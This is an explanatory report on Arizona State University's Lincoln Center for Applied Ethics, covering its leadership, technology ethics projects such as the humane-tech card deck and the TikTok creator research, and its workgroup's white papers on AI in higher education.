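# AI and emerging technology programs at Arizona State University's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics

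## The center's aims, organization and leadership

The Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics is a research and teaching center at Arizona State University (ASU), a public university in the Phoenix area. It is part of the humanities division of ASU's College of Liberal Arts and Sciences. The center supports student scholars, gives grants to faculty, holds public talks and brings together professors from other departments who are interested in ethics. Since 2020, much of its work has been about technology, and a faculty group it convenes has written white papers on artificial intelligence. Most of the public record comes from the center itself or from ASU News, the university's news service. These sources are good evidence of the center's aims at a given date, but weaker evidence of how well it achieved them.

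### Founding and endowment

Joan and David Lincoln established the center in 1998, according to the ASU Foundation's *Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics*. David Lincoln founded Lincoln Laser, where he developed a precision cutting technology in the 1970s. He would often say that "good ethics is good business," according to ASU News' *ASU mourns the loss of David Lincoln, benefactor and ASU trustee* (2018). Joan Lincoln was a ceramicist with an ASU degree who served as mayor of Paradise Valley, a town bordering Phoenix. She died in 2016, and he died in March 2018 at 92.

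The couple's gifts extended beyond the center. They set up an endowment to support Lincoln Professors and fellows in many disciplines. They also paid for an endowed chair in ethics, the Lincoln Scholars program for students, and a travel fellowship that takes ASU students to the Chautauqua Institution, a summer lecture and arts community in New York State. ASU News did not report the amounts. Part of the Lincoln money supports people whose main jobs are elsewhere in the university, so it is hard to say where the center's own work ends.

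### Applied ethics, humane technology and co-creation

Applied ethics is the use of ethical reasoning on practical questions, such as what a hospital owes a particular kind of patient or how a firm should build a product. Elizabeth Langland, who became the center's director in 2020, gave other examples in ASU News' *Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics moves to the humanities, appoints new director*: why a business should want ethical practices, how doctors ought to behave toward patients, and the engineer's duty to make sure bridges don't collapse. On this view, ethics is part of every field, so an ethics center could sit almost anywhere in a university.

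Since about 2020, the center has used the term "humane technology" for technology designed around human values and well-being. Arizona State University's biography of Erica O'Neil, who manages the center's research programs, describes the idea as managing technology ethically, aligning it with human values, and empowering its users. ASU News' *New direction of Lincoln Center brings co-creative research on humane technology*, from 2021, listed complaints behind the idea, including screen addiction, exhaustion from video calls, misinformation and lost intimacy, which new technologies had caused and the pandemic had made worse. The term names a goal, but the center's definition gives outsiders no way to check whether a product has met it. Fronteras Desk's *New director of ASU's Lincoln Center is focusing on more ethical technology*, a public radio item, raised the doubt that "humane technology"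 might look like a contradiction in such a lucrative industry.

After its 2020 reorganization, the center adopted co-creation, in which people do research or design together with those it concerns. For example, a researcher studying office workers would describe the problem and choose the research questions with them, rather than just observing them and publishing the findings. The center's most visible use of this approach was a series of workshops called the Human(e) Tech Design Studio. Gaymon Bennett, then the incoming director, explained the reasoning to ASU News (2023). He said the humanities have long admired the lone scholarly genius. He did not object to specialization itself, but worried that it becomes a handicap when scholars lose the ability to work inventively with people from other walks of life.

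### How the mission changed

The center's stated purpose did not always include technology. *Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics*, an undated page on Arizona State University's social science website that probably predates 2020, says the center explores "how best to live together as a human community" and does not use the word "technology".

In June 2020 ASU News announced that the center was moving to the humanities under a new director, with a new focus on ethical innovation and humane technologies. Jeffrey Cohen, the dean of humanities, presented this as a way to fulfill the Lincoln family's founding vision, and Langland hoped to work with other departments and with technologists outside the university. *Lincoln Center Research Initiatives* (O'Neil, March 2022) described the center's subject as emerging technology and responsible innovation, and its methods as co-creation and participatory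 research. *Sarah Florini, author of 'Beyond Hashtags,' joins Lincoln Center* (ASU News, September 2023) gave its mission as to "engage the humanities to shape technologies keyed to human flourishing" by helping students, faculty, entrepreneurs and the wider community examine how technologies affect their lives. None of these statements singled out AI.

AI became prominent at the center in 2024. That August, ASU News' *ASU Professor Joan McGregor named new director of Lincoln Center* (2024) gave the center's current mission as "exploring responsible uses of AI and the development of more humane technologies". Outside funding may have contributed to this focus. Four months earlier, the National Humanities Center, a US institute for humanities research, had chosen the center as one of four organizations for the second phase of its AI curriculum project, according to ASU News' *National Humanities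 Center renews partnership with Lincoln Center for responsible AI research* (2024). The August announcement also said that research under McGregor would expand beyond AI into bioethics, support for ASU's new medical school, and the cultivation of virtue and character in higher education.

By 2026 the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics had widened its mission to ethics in general. It now calls itself "the ethics hub of the university" and describes its mission as fostering ethical behavior that leads to "positive outcomes in all aspects of life". The mission statement no longer mentions technology. The slogan still refers to "human flourishing", but the center now hopes to promote it by shaping "ethical futures" rather than technologies, as it did in 2023.

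The new mission looks more like a return to the center's founding belief than a change of direction. ASU News described that belief in 2020 in almost the same words, saying that ethical behavior can create "better and more positive outcomes in every facet of ...". If so, the technology years were a long special project inside a general ethics center. A mission statement is also easy to rewrite, and AI work did not stop when this one changed. The menu on the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics' *Affiliated Faculty* page still lists "Responsible AI Curriculum" under research, the only one of the six entries there whose title refers to AI or technology.

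### Directors since 2020

Langland took over in July 2020. She is a scholar of Victorian literature who had been at ASU since 2007, as a vice provost, a dean and then director of its Institute for Humanities Research. Bennett came in with her as associate director. The two had begun working together on humane technology, the center's new theme, in 2019, at a symposium on its future that the Institute for Humanities Research held in Washington, D.C. Bennett had doctorates in cultural anthropology and philosophical theology and had done ethnographic work on spirituality in Silicon Valley.

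In June 2023 ASU named Bennett director, as Langland retired. Bennett had been living with lung cancer since 2021, and he died on February 1, 2024, at 52. According to his obituary, ASU News' *In memoriam* (2024), he was appointed in the fall of 2023, and his illness kept him from ever assuming the directorship. However, the announcement of his appointment is from June, and ASU News called him the center's director when it wrote about his successor. Most likely, he held the title but could do little or none of the job.

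Sarah Florini, an associate professor of film and media studies who works on race and technology, became associate director in July 2023 and served as interim director after Bennett's death. While she was interim director, the center started three workgroups on humane technology and received an award for its work on responsible AI and algorithmic justice.

Joan McGregor, a philosopher whose research covers bioethics, environmental ethics and food, became director on August 15, 2024. She had been a Lincoln Professor since 2002. She planned to build "a premiere ethics center in the United States". She was still director in April 2026, according to ASU News' *'Founding Values' event series invites ASU community to reflect on democracy* (2026). Some web pages still give Florini's former title of interim director, but Arizona State University's expert directory lists her as an affiliate of the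 center.

The wider mission fits McGregor's interests about as well as humane technology fitted Bennett's. The dean who welcomed her also cited technological advances as a reason applied ethics was urgent, so she may not be the only reason for the change. Still, the largest new project of her first months had little to do with technology.

### The civic virtues grant and the Founding Values series

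That project is Cultivating Civic Virtues Through Action, which won a $1 million grant in 2024 from Lilly Endowment, a private foundation, through the Program for Leadership and Character at Wake Forest University. ASU News' *ASU researchers awarded $1M grant to cultivate civic virtues* named a team of four: McGregor, Tyler DesRoches from the School of Sustainability, Cristy Guleserian from the teachers college, and Juliann Vitullo of the Humanities Lab, an ASU unit that runs courses on social problems. They wanted undergraduates at Arizona's public universities to practice civility, empathy, humility, openness to other perspectives and what they call civic grace.

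Under the plan, a group of faculty from different fields first share tools and strategies for bringing character development into teaching, then teach Humanities Lab courses in pairs or teams. The first courses open to students in fall 2025, and the whole effort runs for three years. AI is peripheral to the plan. DesRoches argued that digital technology and AI make good character in "those behind the machines" more important than ever, and Guleserian hoped the work would foster practical wisdom, Aristotle's term for good judgment about particular cases. The announcement described the courses and faculty groups but did not explain how to tell whether students became more civil or humble.

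The $1 million civics grant came to the center with its new director, McGregor, and was not money that the center moved from AI. ASU News described the project as "just funded" a week after she started, so she and her colleagues must have applied for the grant earlier. The project is now listed on the center's research menu and has courses and its own student group.

The center's discretionary money is harder to trace. Its seed grants pay faculty in any field to develop applied ethics programs in research, teaching or public engagement. The deadline for the spring 2026 round was February 13. The center lists annual reports for the academic years 2020–21 through 2024–25, a series that begins with its move to the humanities. The ASU Foundation's donor page has no budget or staff numbers.

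The shift is clearer in the center's public events. In April 2026 the center held Founding Values: America 250 Years Later, a series of six events for the 250th anniversary of the Declaration of Independence. Angela Rodriguez, the assistant director, coordinated the series and had asked students, faculty and community members for proposals the previous fall. She wanted people to "depoliticize their values" and discuss how well the country was living up to its founding ones. The topics included patriotism, the press, Thomas Paine and the military, and H. R. McMaster, a retired general and former national security advisor, gave a lecture. Only one of the six titles, "Protections for the Digital Age", referred to technology.

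ASU News tags its stories by university unit, so coverage can be roughly compared over time. From mid-April to the end of August 2024, it ran five stories under the center's name. Three were about AI, one was about a computer science student who enters hackathons, and one announced McGregor's appointment. From January to early May 2026, it ran six. Two were about Daryl Davis, a Black musician known for talking members of the Ku Klux Klan into leaving it, two were about Founding Values, and one was about a lecture on fascism that the center shared with eight other units. The sixth profiled student scholars, one of whom had studied AI in a legal setting.

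These numbers are small, and they measure publicity rather than effort. The tally also omits September 2025, when ASU News covered a new white paper on AI literacy from the center's series. But the center's own selection of press coverage shows the same shift, with AI going from its most prominent subject to one of several. Of the three items in its *Lincoln Center in the media*, dated November 2025 to March 2026, two are about Davis and one is about podcasting.

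### Lincoln Professors and affiliated faculty

Lincoln Professors are one of two groups of ASU faculty who have a formal tie to the center but do not necessarily work for it. The title honors faculty whose research, teaching or public work touches on applied ethics. According to the Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics' *Lincoln Professors*, they attend events, advise the director, sit on review boards and committees, and help students who are writing honors theses through the center. In return, they have access to research support reserved for them. McGregor held the title for more than two decades before she led the center.

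Arizona State University's *Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics*, a directory of experts for journalists, lists ten people "based out of or affiliated with" the center. They include a constitutional lawyer, a biochemist, a conservation biologist, a scholar of social work and an engineer who writes about military technology. Affiliation is a loose tie, since most of them have a home school and several also belong to other centers. Dave Guston, who works on technology policy, is listed with seven units, including the Lincoln Center. Melissa Wilson, a geneticist, is listed with five.

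A genetics paper by Wilson is therefore not a Lincoln Center paper, and not everything Guston writes on technology policy is one either, though the subject is close to the center's own. Counting affiliates' publications would make the center look like one of the most productive technology ethics groups in the country by crediting it with work that other units housed and other funders paid for. A safer test is whether the center convened the authors, paid for the work or published it. The AI white papers clearly meet this test because the center convenes the group that writes them. Florini's federally funded study of TikTok creators is harder to classify because she was associate director when the grant arrived, but her professorship is in the English department.

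## Research and public projects on emerging technology

The center worked on the ethics of technology for at least a decade before it took up humane technology. One large early project on weapons, from 2009, relied on experts. After 2020 the center turned to remote work, social media and bioengineering, and began asking artists and users as well as experts what was wrong with a technology.

### Military technology before 2020

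In 2009 the center began managing the Consortium on Emerging Technologies, Military Operations, and National Security (CETMONS), an ASU-led research network. According to *Organization analyzes how new war weapons will impact society* (2009), an ASU press release, the partners were ethics centers at Case Western Reserve University and the US Naval Academy, and a robotics laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Researchers from the Department of Defense and General Dynamics, a defense contractor, also took part. They presumably knew the technology well, but their employers buy or build it.

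Brad Allenby, an ASU engineering professor, chaired the consortium. He argued that the military thinks about what its technology does in war and neglects what happens when the same technology reaches civilian life. One of his examples was an insect-sized robot that could spy and kill. In civilian hands, such robots might threaten privacy, and if the public then opposed them, the military could lose a tool it needed. Allenby wanted researchers to study both the military and civilian effects, and he said no part of government was doing so.

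The consortium had ten research groups, whose job was to write grant proposals and build scenarios and case studies. One of them, on "enhanced warfighters", looked at ways to keep soldiers awake longer or stop them from aging. Allenby asked what should happen to such soldiers after the war, and whether someone would have to "de-enhance" them. He also asked whether armies should let a robot kill a soldier with no human involved in the decision, and whether the laws of war permit it. The release came out when the groups were just starting, so it contains no findings.

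The network lasted at least five years. *The Science, Technology, and Ethics of National Security* (2012), a conference program from the Tufts Institute for Global Leadership, lists Allenby as a participant, by then Lincoln Professor of Engineering and Ethics. Grantome, a database of research grants, lists CETMONS as a partner in a project to compare cyber warfare with the ethical principles behind the Hague and Geneva conventions. The consortium's own conference opened with a session on autonomous robotic weapons (CETMONS, 2014).

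It is unclear how much of this later work the Lincoln Center did. The 2014 speakers met at Case Western's law school, and the head of the university's ethics center moderated the opening session, so a partner may have done most of the organizing by then.

### The Human(e) Tech Design Studio

The Human(e) Tech Design Studio was a series of workshops for academics, technologists and people the center called "changemakers". It began online in February 2021, during the COVID-19 pandemic. ASU News described two rounds that spring, each with two sessions a few weeks apart.

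Katina Michael, the director of an ASU group on technology and policy, hosted a round on the future of work. Participants listed how relying on technology had changed their working lives and discussed where society might end up if this continued. Rosemarie Garland-Thomson, an emeritus professor of English and bioethics at Emory University, hosted a round on disability, bodies and work. Participants shared stories about how their bodies had coped with working from home, and many described discomfort such as back and neck pain.

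At the end of each round, the group turned what it had heard into questions beginning "How might we", a common design exercise meant to make complaints into problems people can work on. One was "How might we design work that leads us to community?" Another was about how to design technology that reflects human diversity. These questions are so broad that an engineer would hardly know what to build. The complaints about back pain seem more useful, since they point to things an employer could change, such as desks, chairs and hours without a break.

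The group first met in person on November 19 and 20, 2022. ASU News' *On healing and tools for mending* says the meeting followed "nearly three years" of online conversation, but the studios had started only 21 months earlier. By then the center had turned the group's conversations into a deck of cards, and the meeting was mostly about how to use it.

### The Humane Technology Tarot Deck

At the meeting, Gaymon Bennett, then the center's associate director, explained why the group had chosen tarot cards. The group wanted its conversations to produce something tangible but also valued how they connected people, so it looked for everyday things that offer structure and leave room for invention. Tarot cards fit because the pictures are fixed, but readers have to work out what they mean for their own situation.

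The deck has 22 cards, numbered from 0 to 21 like the major arcana of a tarot pack. Neil Smith, an illustrator and former senior art editor at the journal *Nature*, drew them. The full set is on the Lincoln Center's website, where the project is called the *Humane Tech Oracle Card Deck*. A few cards refer to the technology business, such as The Technocrat, The Charismatic Leader and Innovation Culture. The Doula, The Toolbox and Rest as Resistance suggest help or relief. Many others, like The River and The Tides, have no obvious link to technology.

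At the November meeting, participants spent several hours designing exercises with the cards on repair and trust. The exercises were meant for people trying to work out how to give and receive care, and for people who had lost trust in institutions and wanted support from a community. Participants then presented their prototypes to test users, who suggested improvements.

The web page has no instructions, but a question from the meeting's host, Tamara Christensen of the Idea Farm Co-op, suggests how a session could go. Christensen asked which stories about healing and mending people could find in the cards. For example, a group of office workers who distrust the software their employer uses to monitor them might draw The Technocrat. Each person could tell a story that it brings to mind, perhaps about a manager who reads a dashboard instead of talking to the staff. If the next card were The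 Council of Elders, they could discuss whose judgment they would trust more. They might finish with a question of their own, such as how staff could get a say over what the software records.

By the end, these workers would know more about what they resent and what they want. Someone might raise a problem that no survey would have covered. But they would not learn from the cards what the software records or whether it has changed how hard anyone works, because people can fit a story to almost any picture.

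Nobody seems to have measured whether the deck changes what people think or do. Test users suggested improvements to the experience. A better test would compare groups that used the deck with groups that talked for the same length of time, or ask people months later whether they had changed anything. The center discussed using the deck for training in workplaces and classrooms, which would have been a good opportunity for such a test.

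Other organizations have also made card decks about technology. *The Tarot Cards of Tech*, by the design firm Artefact, prompts product teams to consider how people might abuse a feature or whom it might exclude. Cardographer's *The Moral-IT Deck* was inspired partly by European data protection law, and its makers have published an account of its development and first use. Both decks are for technology designers, who can act on the answers, whereas the Lincoln Center's deck is mainly for people who have to live with technology that others designed. Even a very good session with it might therefore not change the product.

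Marcel O'Gorman, a visiting scholar who also took part in the design studios, addressed this problem by trying to make complaints public. In early 2022 he ran a poster workshop at ASU, modeled on a group of students who had occupied an art school to make protest posters. As he explained in ASU News' *Lincoln Center visiting scholar brings critical design, responsible innovation to ASU* (2022), the students asked artists and people from manufacturing about their concerns, then chose the slogans democratically. O'Gorman wanted people to make posters about "toxic tech culture" in the same way and take them to the street. A poster can show a company or a legislator that people are unhappy, but it is poor evidence of how many are unhappy or whether they are right about the cause. The center's other visiting scholars have included Kishonna Gray and Fernando Mora Dávila.

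### What TikTok creators know about the algorithm

The center's most ambitious participatory project was about TikTok, the short-video app. Sarah Florini and Elizabeth Grumbach, who directs digital humanities at the center, became interested in the app in early 2020. They had noticed how effectively its recommendation algorithm, which picks videos for each user, seemed to sort people into or out of networks of solidarity. From 2021 they worked with the Online Creators Association (TOCA), a group that campaigns for better working conditions for video creators.

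In February and March 2022, they and TOCA held four online panels for disabled, Black, fat and queer creators. In an interview for ASU News' *Professor* (2022), Florini described what they heard. A typical complaint was that someone would call a Black creator a racial slur in a video, the creator would post a reply that repeated the word, and TikTok would take down the reply but leave the original up.

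The panelists also described mass reporting, in which a group of users agrees to report the same creator's videos as offensive and TikTok removes them. The creator can appeal and sometimes gets a video back, but the removal still counts against the account. After enough removals, TikTok bans the account, and the creator loses followers who may have taken years to gather. If the panelists are right, the problem is that TikTok counts removals even after reversing them, which it could fix without changing its recommendation algorithm.

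Participation can add useful knowledge here, because people who have lost videos know how the appeals process works in practice, and an outside researcher might not think to ask about it. But the panelists were not a random sample. An advocacy group organized the panels, partly because it thought TikTok kept critics off TikTok's own panels, so they cannot show how common these experiences are among creators. Leaked information gave some independent support to the suspicion of unfair treatment. It had shown that TikTok limited the reach of some fat, disabled and queer creators, which Florini said the company had presented as a measure against bullying.

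To get beyond anecdotes, the team wanted to build a toolkit that creators could use to run their own experiments. T.X. Watson, a TikTok creator and TOCA administrator, told ASU's student newspaper, The State Press, that it would be like "packaging the scientific method" for people who work on social media (*ASU researchers partner with TikTok creators to produce a research toolkit*, 2022). Watson said academic studies take so long that the platform may change before the results come out.

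In the first of two planned rounds, six to ten creators would use the toolkit to test one common belief about the algorithm. Each creator would then lead a new group in testing its own hypothesis, which would produce six to ten more studies and show where the toolkit was hard to use. The team wanted to pay the creators and put the toolkit online for free. It expected the project to take three years, and in March 2022 it was waiting to hear about a grant from the National Science Foundation.

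Creators who believe a certain hashtag reduces their views could post pairs of similar videos, with and without the hashtag, and compare the numbers. With ten accounts, they could probably detect a large effect but could easily mistake luck for a small one. They would also have trouble answering the question that interested Watson most, whether TikTok's own decisions promote bigotry or its algorithm merely picks up its users' prejudices. A creator would see the same drop in views either way, so researchers would probably need data or documents from inside the company to tell the difference.

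### The NEH grant and its cancellation

In August 2023 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, gave the team $89,906 for a smaller project, in the first round of a program called Dangers and Opportunities of Technology. NEH's *August 2023 Awards for Dangers and Opportunities of Technology* (2023) lists six team projects, and the other five received between $147,840 and $149,999. Florini directed the project with Grumbach and Erica O'Neil, and Watson was the main researcher from TOCA, which represented more than 700 TikTok users.

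The new plan was to interview creators about their folk theories, the informal explanations users develop for how an algorithm works, and to compare these with academic theories. According to ASU News' *National Endowment for the Humanities recognizes ASU team for humanities research* (2023), the team wanted to record what creators know and how they learn it. Neither NEH's description nor this announcement mentioned the toolkit.

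Interviews are a sensible way to study folk theories, but they cannot show whether the theories are true. *Folk Theory*, an article from the German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, warns that inaccurate theories can lead creators to make wrong decisions. Comparing creators' views with those of academics could reveal disagreements worth investigating, but it would not settle who is right, because academics usually have to study the algorithm from outside too.

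NEH probably canceled the grant shortly before it was due to end. *NEH Grants* (2026), an exhibit in a lawsuit, reproduces the agency's list of grants to cancel on April 1, 2025, which includes the TikTok project with an end date of May 31, 2025. It is unlikely that the project was spared, since PBS, citing the judge's decision, reported that only about 40 grants from the Biden years survived the cuts.

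The project lost two months but very little money. NEH had already paid $81,669 of the $82,704 it had funded, leaving about $1,035. Another ASU grant from the same program, for a book on AI in US intelligence, was on the list with none of its $68,915 paid. In May 2026 a federal judge ruled that the mass termination of more than 1,400 NEH grants was unlawful and unconstitutional, according to ACLS, an association of scholarly societies and one of the plaintiffs. For the TikTok team, the ruling probably matters more as a principle than for the money.

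The project has produced few public results. Florini's CV, which runs to late 2024, lists the panels and a 2022 conference talk with Watson on research methods for TikTok, but no article or report from the grant. Academic work often takes a year or more to appear, so some may have been published since. In October 2024, Grumbach was still studying how creators deal with bias in the algorithm, according to ASU News' *The next chapter* (2024).

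She and Florini are also interested more broadly in the digital humanities, a field whose scholars use computers to study culture and examine how computers affect it. Florini joined the steering committee of ASU's Digital Humanities Initiative in fall 2023.

### The 2023 summer institute on bioengineering

NEH also paid for a four-week course for college teachers, which the center ran with ASU's Center for Biology and Society. The course covered bioengineering, including stem cells, genome editing and devices that connect to the brain. NEH's *Our SHARED Future* lists its dates as June 12 to July 7, 2023. O'Neil directed the course with Jason Robert, a life sciences professor who had belonged to the military technology consortium in 2009.

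The participants taught humanities subjects such as philosophy and English. They came from Arizona and other states, including Maine, New York and Texas, and several worked at community colleges. In ASU News' *NEH Summer Institute creates space for humanists to engage in the sciences* (2023), Robert argued for training them because students, especially in general education courses, benefit from professors who can speak competently about science. O'Neil added that scientists should not be solely responsible for teaching the next generation about ethics.

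The teachers read an edition of *Frankenstein* annotated for scientists and engineers, and they did some laboratory work. In one experiment, they worked with bacteria and a jellyfish protein that glows green. In this standard exercise, students give the bacteria the gene for the protein, and the colonies that take it up glow under ultraviolet light. The exercise might help a philosophy teacher see which parts of genetic engineering are routine and which are difficult, and so choose better examples for a class.

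On the last day the teachers presented their plans for using what they had learned at their own institutions. Those quoted in ASU News' *NEH Summer Institute leaves impression on humanities scholars from across the US* (2023) were enthusiastic, and Robert said he was hopeful about the impact, but the teachers had not yet tried any of it on students. The effect could be checked fairly easily, for example by counting how many of the planned classes took place and looking at what students did in them, but neither ASU nor NEH seems to have published a follow-up. At least one participant continued the work after the institute. John Muthyala, an English professor at the University of Southern Maine, interviewed the others for an online archive and gave a public talk about the institute that December, listed in the University of Maine's *Why Bioengineering Needs the Humanities* (2023).

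## The AI and Ethics Workgroup and its white papers

Most of the center's own writing on AI comes from its AI and Ethics Workgroup, made up of ASU faculty, which has produced one white paper a year since 2024. The papers are about how universities should decide whether and how to use AI. ASU was making many such decisions at the time. The university became the first to partner with OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, in January 2024, around when the workgroup started.

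### Members and goals

Sarah Florini, then the center's interim director, and Erica O'Neil set up the AI and Ethics Workgroup and another on AI and sustainability. O'Neil asked in ASU News whether the Southwest should use its drinking water to cool data centers so that people can avoid writing their own emails. Florini chairs the ethics group with Nicholas Proferes, who studies data ethics and policy. The center's *AI & Ethics* page lists six other members: Marisa Duarte, Camilla Fojas, Alexander Halavais, Jaime Kirtz, Michael Simeone and Shawn Walker. Most work in schools of social science or social transformation, and none comes from a computer science or philosophy department, so they are better placed to study how people talk about and use AI than to judge what the models can do.

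The group says it wants to establish ethical guidelines and frameworks for developing and deploying AI. Going by their abstracts, the three papers are looser than that, offering questions to ask, a way of thinking about literacy, and a primer on the word "AI".

### Seed grants

The center also funds faculty projects through seed grants of up to $5,000 per project per year. According to the center's *Seed Grants* page, a team needs at least two people, one of them on an ASU faculty track. The center favors projects that are likely to win outside funding or produce something for the public. Recipients must develop their project into an application for a larger grant, and either write an article about the project or give the center an interview.

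The center made four awards in 2024, two in 2025 and six in 2026. None is mainly about AI. The 2026 projects include a teacher institute on book bans, a survey of students who work at the ASU Farm, and an installation where visitors work out what it would mean to use the Moon for the benefit of all countries. A few deal with other technology, such as video games and biomedical engineering. The grant program is small, with the twelve awards totaling at most $60,000.

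### How stories steer adoption

The workgroup published *AI and Higher Education*, subtitled *Trajectories and Questions*, in August 2024. ASU's announcement gave the subtitle as "Questions and Projections". The paper starts from the observation that generative AI spreads through many separate decisions, as when a dean buys licenses, an instructor rewrites a syllabus, or a student opens a chatbot. The group thinks that stories in the news and popular culture help shape what each of these people believes the technology is for. In ASU News' *ASU workgroup addresses ethical questions about the use of AI*, Proferes explained that stories make some roles for a technology easy to see and others hard to see. The group therefore wants academics to examine the stories as well as the systems, and to work out together what they want AI to accomplish.

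ASU's president, Michael Crow, has since provided good examples, calling AI the "great equalizer" and a "hyperspeed calculator" (ASU News, *How AI is changing college*, 2026). Calling AI an equalizer makes a professor who bans it seem to be holding poorer students back, while calling it a calculator implies that nobody needs to worry much about wrong answers. Both comparisons have some truth to them, but anyone who accepts either has partly decided how to treat AI in a course before looking at that course.

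It is harder to say how much stories about AI affect its adoption. A student may use a chatbot because it is free and saves three hours, and criticizing the stories would not change that. Florini told ASU News that stories about AI reveal more about the cultural imagination than about how people use it, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they steer adoption. Perhaps they influence what universities buy more than what students do. To find out, researchers would have to compare people who heard different stories and then faced the same choice.

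Proferes also thought universities had "a brief window" to reflect before AI use became more widespread. ASU began offering ChatGPT accounts to all its students and employees in October 2025, 14 months after the paper came out.

### AI literacy and practical wisdom

The group's 2025 paper is *Escaping Flatland: Understanding Multi-Dimensional Potentials of AI Literacies in College Research and Writing*. AI literacy is the knowledge and judgment needed to use, assess or decline AI tools. The title refers to Edwin Abbott's novella about a two-dimensional world whose inhabitants cannot imagine a third dimension. The ASU News article "Escaping Flatland" lists eight authors: every member of the workgroup except Fojas, plus Michael Stancliff, who directs the writing program on ASU's West Valley campus.

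Simeone said *AI Literacy* (2026) began as a response to how people were applying the word "literacy" to AI. The group wants literacy to include knowing when and why to use AI and understanding the social systems around it, as well as skills such as writing good prompts. Duarte's list of what students should consider includes privacy, intellectual property and environmental impact. The paper traces this broader idea of literacy to Paulo Freire, a Brazilian educator who in 1970 described literacy as the ability to question and change society, beyond the technical skill of reading.

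Proferes considers practical wisdom, Aristotle's *phronesis*, a key part of literacy. Proferes said AI should not replace human empathy in situations such as counseling a fellow student or dealing with patients. Someone could write an excellent prompt for a condolence letter and still be wrong to send the result. No list of rules would cover every such case, so people have to learn from practice. Proferes warned against treating ethics as a box to check once.

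*Lessons from Real-World Deployment of a Cognition-Preserving Writing Tool* (2026) reports interviews with students who had used an AI writing tool designed to keep them thinking. The students treated its output as negotiable, and when they found invented citations, they checked claims in outside databases. *What does it mean to use AI critically?* (2026) likewise treats critical literacy as something learners do when they judge whether a particular output suits their purpose. Neither study shows that students get better at judging AI output with practice, and both leave that question to future research.

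The workgroup also does not specify how to measure AI literacy. Simeone said the goal was to start a conversation, not to define AI literacy rigidly. That is reasonable for a first paper, but a university that wants to teach AI literacy will eventually have to assess whether students have learned it.

### AI as a sociotechnical system

In *What is AI?* (2026), the group argues that "AI" is not a technical term. It says the things people call AI have in common only the general aim of imitating human thinking, language and problem-solving by computation. The group prefers to see AI as a sociotechnical system, meaning a technology together with the people, institutions, habits and ideas that shape its use. At ASU, that would include the model behind ChatGPT, the agreement with OpenAI, the rules in each syllabus, and the belief that employers expect graduates to use AI.

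Bender (2026) similarly notes that people apply the term "AI" to unrelated technologies, including systems that predict protein shapes. Dahlke (2024), in *A.I. go by many names*, finds that common definitions emphasize technical properties and neglect social purpose. Because the term is vague, it is unclear whether a syllabus that bans "AI" also bans grammar checkers.

The group adds that how people think of AI affects when they use it and when they "may constrain or refuse its use". People who see AI as a single unstoppable force can only adapt to it, but if they see it as a collection of products and habits, they can accept some and refuse others. This is psychologically plausible, but people can also refuse a technology without a sociotechnical definition of it. Many countries have banned asbestos, for example, which is a well-defined group of minerals. The sociotechnical definition seems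 more useful for finding places to intervene, because a university that cannot change how a model works can still change the contract or the syllabus.

### An example: drafting with a chatbot

ASU's English department lets instructors prohibit AI, permit it with citation, or permit it with directions for prompting, according to The State Press' *ASU offers students, faculty, researchers ChatGPT Edu access starting Oct. 1* (2025). Layne Ilderton, who teaches first-year composition, chose to permit it with citation. Another instructor might use the workgroup's papers to decide whether students may use a chatbot to draft their three argumentative essays.

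*AI and Higher Education* would have the instructor begin with the purpose of the essays and the stories people tell about AI. A colleague might say that students will use these tools at work anyway, which is probably true, but schools still teach arithmetic even though adults use calculators at work. If the instructor wants students to learn to find and defend a thesis, a chatbot that writes the first draft does that work for them, because most people find and defend a thesis while drafting.

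*Escaping Flatland* suggests looking more closely at what students would do with the chatbot. A student who writes a draft and then asks for the strongest counterargument is still doing the work, unlike one who pastes in the assignment and submits the answer. But under a complete ban, students would get no practice in judging what a chatbot gives them.

The instructor would then use *What is AI?* to ask exactly what the rule covers. ASU's *ChatGPT Edu* page lists an add-in for Microsoft Word, so students could encounter the chatbot in the program they use to write the essay. A rule about activities would be clearer than a rule about "AI". The instructor might have students write the first essay in class without a chatbot, use one only for criticism on the second, and use one for drafting on the third if they explain which suggestions they rejected and why.

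The papers' reasoning helps the instructor considerably. It rules out copying a policy from elsewhere without asking what the course is for, and it makes refusal a respectable choice. But it leaves open how much a student loses by drafting one essay with a chatbot, how to enforce the rule for the second essay, and what to do about a student still learning English, for whom a chatbot might remove an unfair obstacle. Another instructor could ask all the same questions and ban chatbots for the whole term.

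The workgroup would presumably leave such differences to practical wisdom. But practical wisdom comes from experience with similar cases, and chatbots change quickly. An instructor who learned in 2024 what chatbots were good and bad at would have had to relearn much of it by 2026.

### Language models as writing technologies

In *Escaping Flatland*, the group encourages readers to think of large language models, the systems behind chatbots, as new writing technologies rather than precursors of general AI. This is partly advice about what to focus on, since a composition class may learn more from examining the text on the screen than from arguing about whether machines will one day have minds.

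It is too narrow as a description of what models do in late 2026. ASU now lists GPT-6 Astra as the most advanced model in its ChatGPT service. The service also includes an agent that writes code, another that researches a question across many websites, and a workspace that completes multi-step tasks across a user's files and apps. ASU also lists Dots, agents with their own cloud computer and browser that keep working after the user closes the laptop. Ordinary student accounts have no credits for the features that use them, and students who want more access need a professor's endorsement.

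An agent that finds and reads the sources, runs the analysis and writes it up has done most of a research project. The prose may be the smallest part of that work, even though code and research reports are also writing in a sense. A student who thinks of the agent as a writing tool might cite its help with the wording and overlook that it also chose the evidence. The breadth of these abilities also makes it harder to dismiss the possibility that language models are a step toward general AI.

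### Lost skills and the evidence from trials

Stancliff warned that students who use AI just to get a task done risk "cognitive laziness" and could lose skills by skipping the problem-solving. Several recent experiments have measured AI's effect on learning, and most of the results are encouraging.

In one of the white papers, *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), instructors designed their own uses of AI, and students' scores rose by 0.32 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.59). If scores follow a bell curve, that gain would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 63rd percentile. The scores came mostly from supervised exams on paper, so they are good evidence of what students can do without AI.

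*AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) bears on the rule that students should try on their own first. In the experiment, 334 university students prepared for an exam with a textbook alone, a textbook and an AI tutor they could use only after reading by themselves, or a tutor without restrictions. Access to the tutor raised scores by 0.23 standard deviations, and requiring students to read first did not help, according to 190researchblog's *How Unrestricted AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning*. The instructor with three essays should therefore not assume that a chatbot is harmless only if students have first tried on their own.

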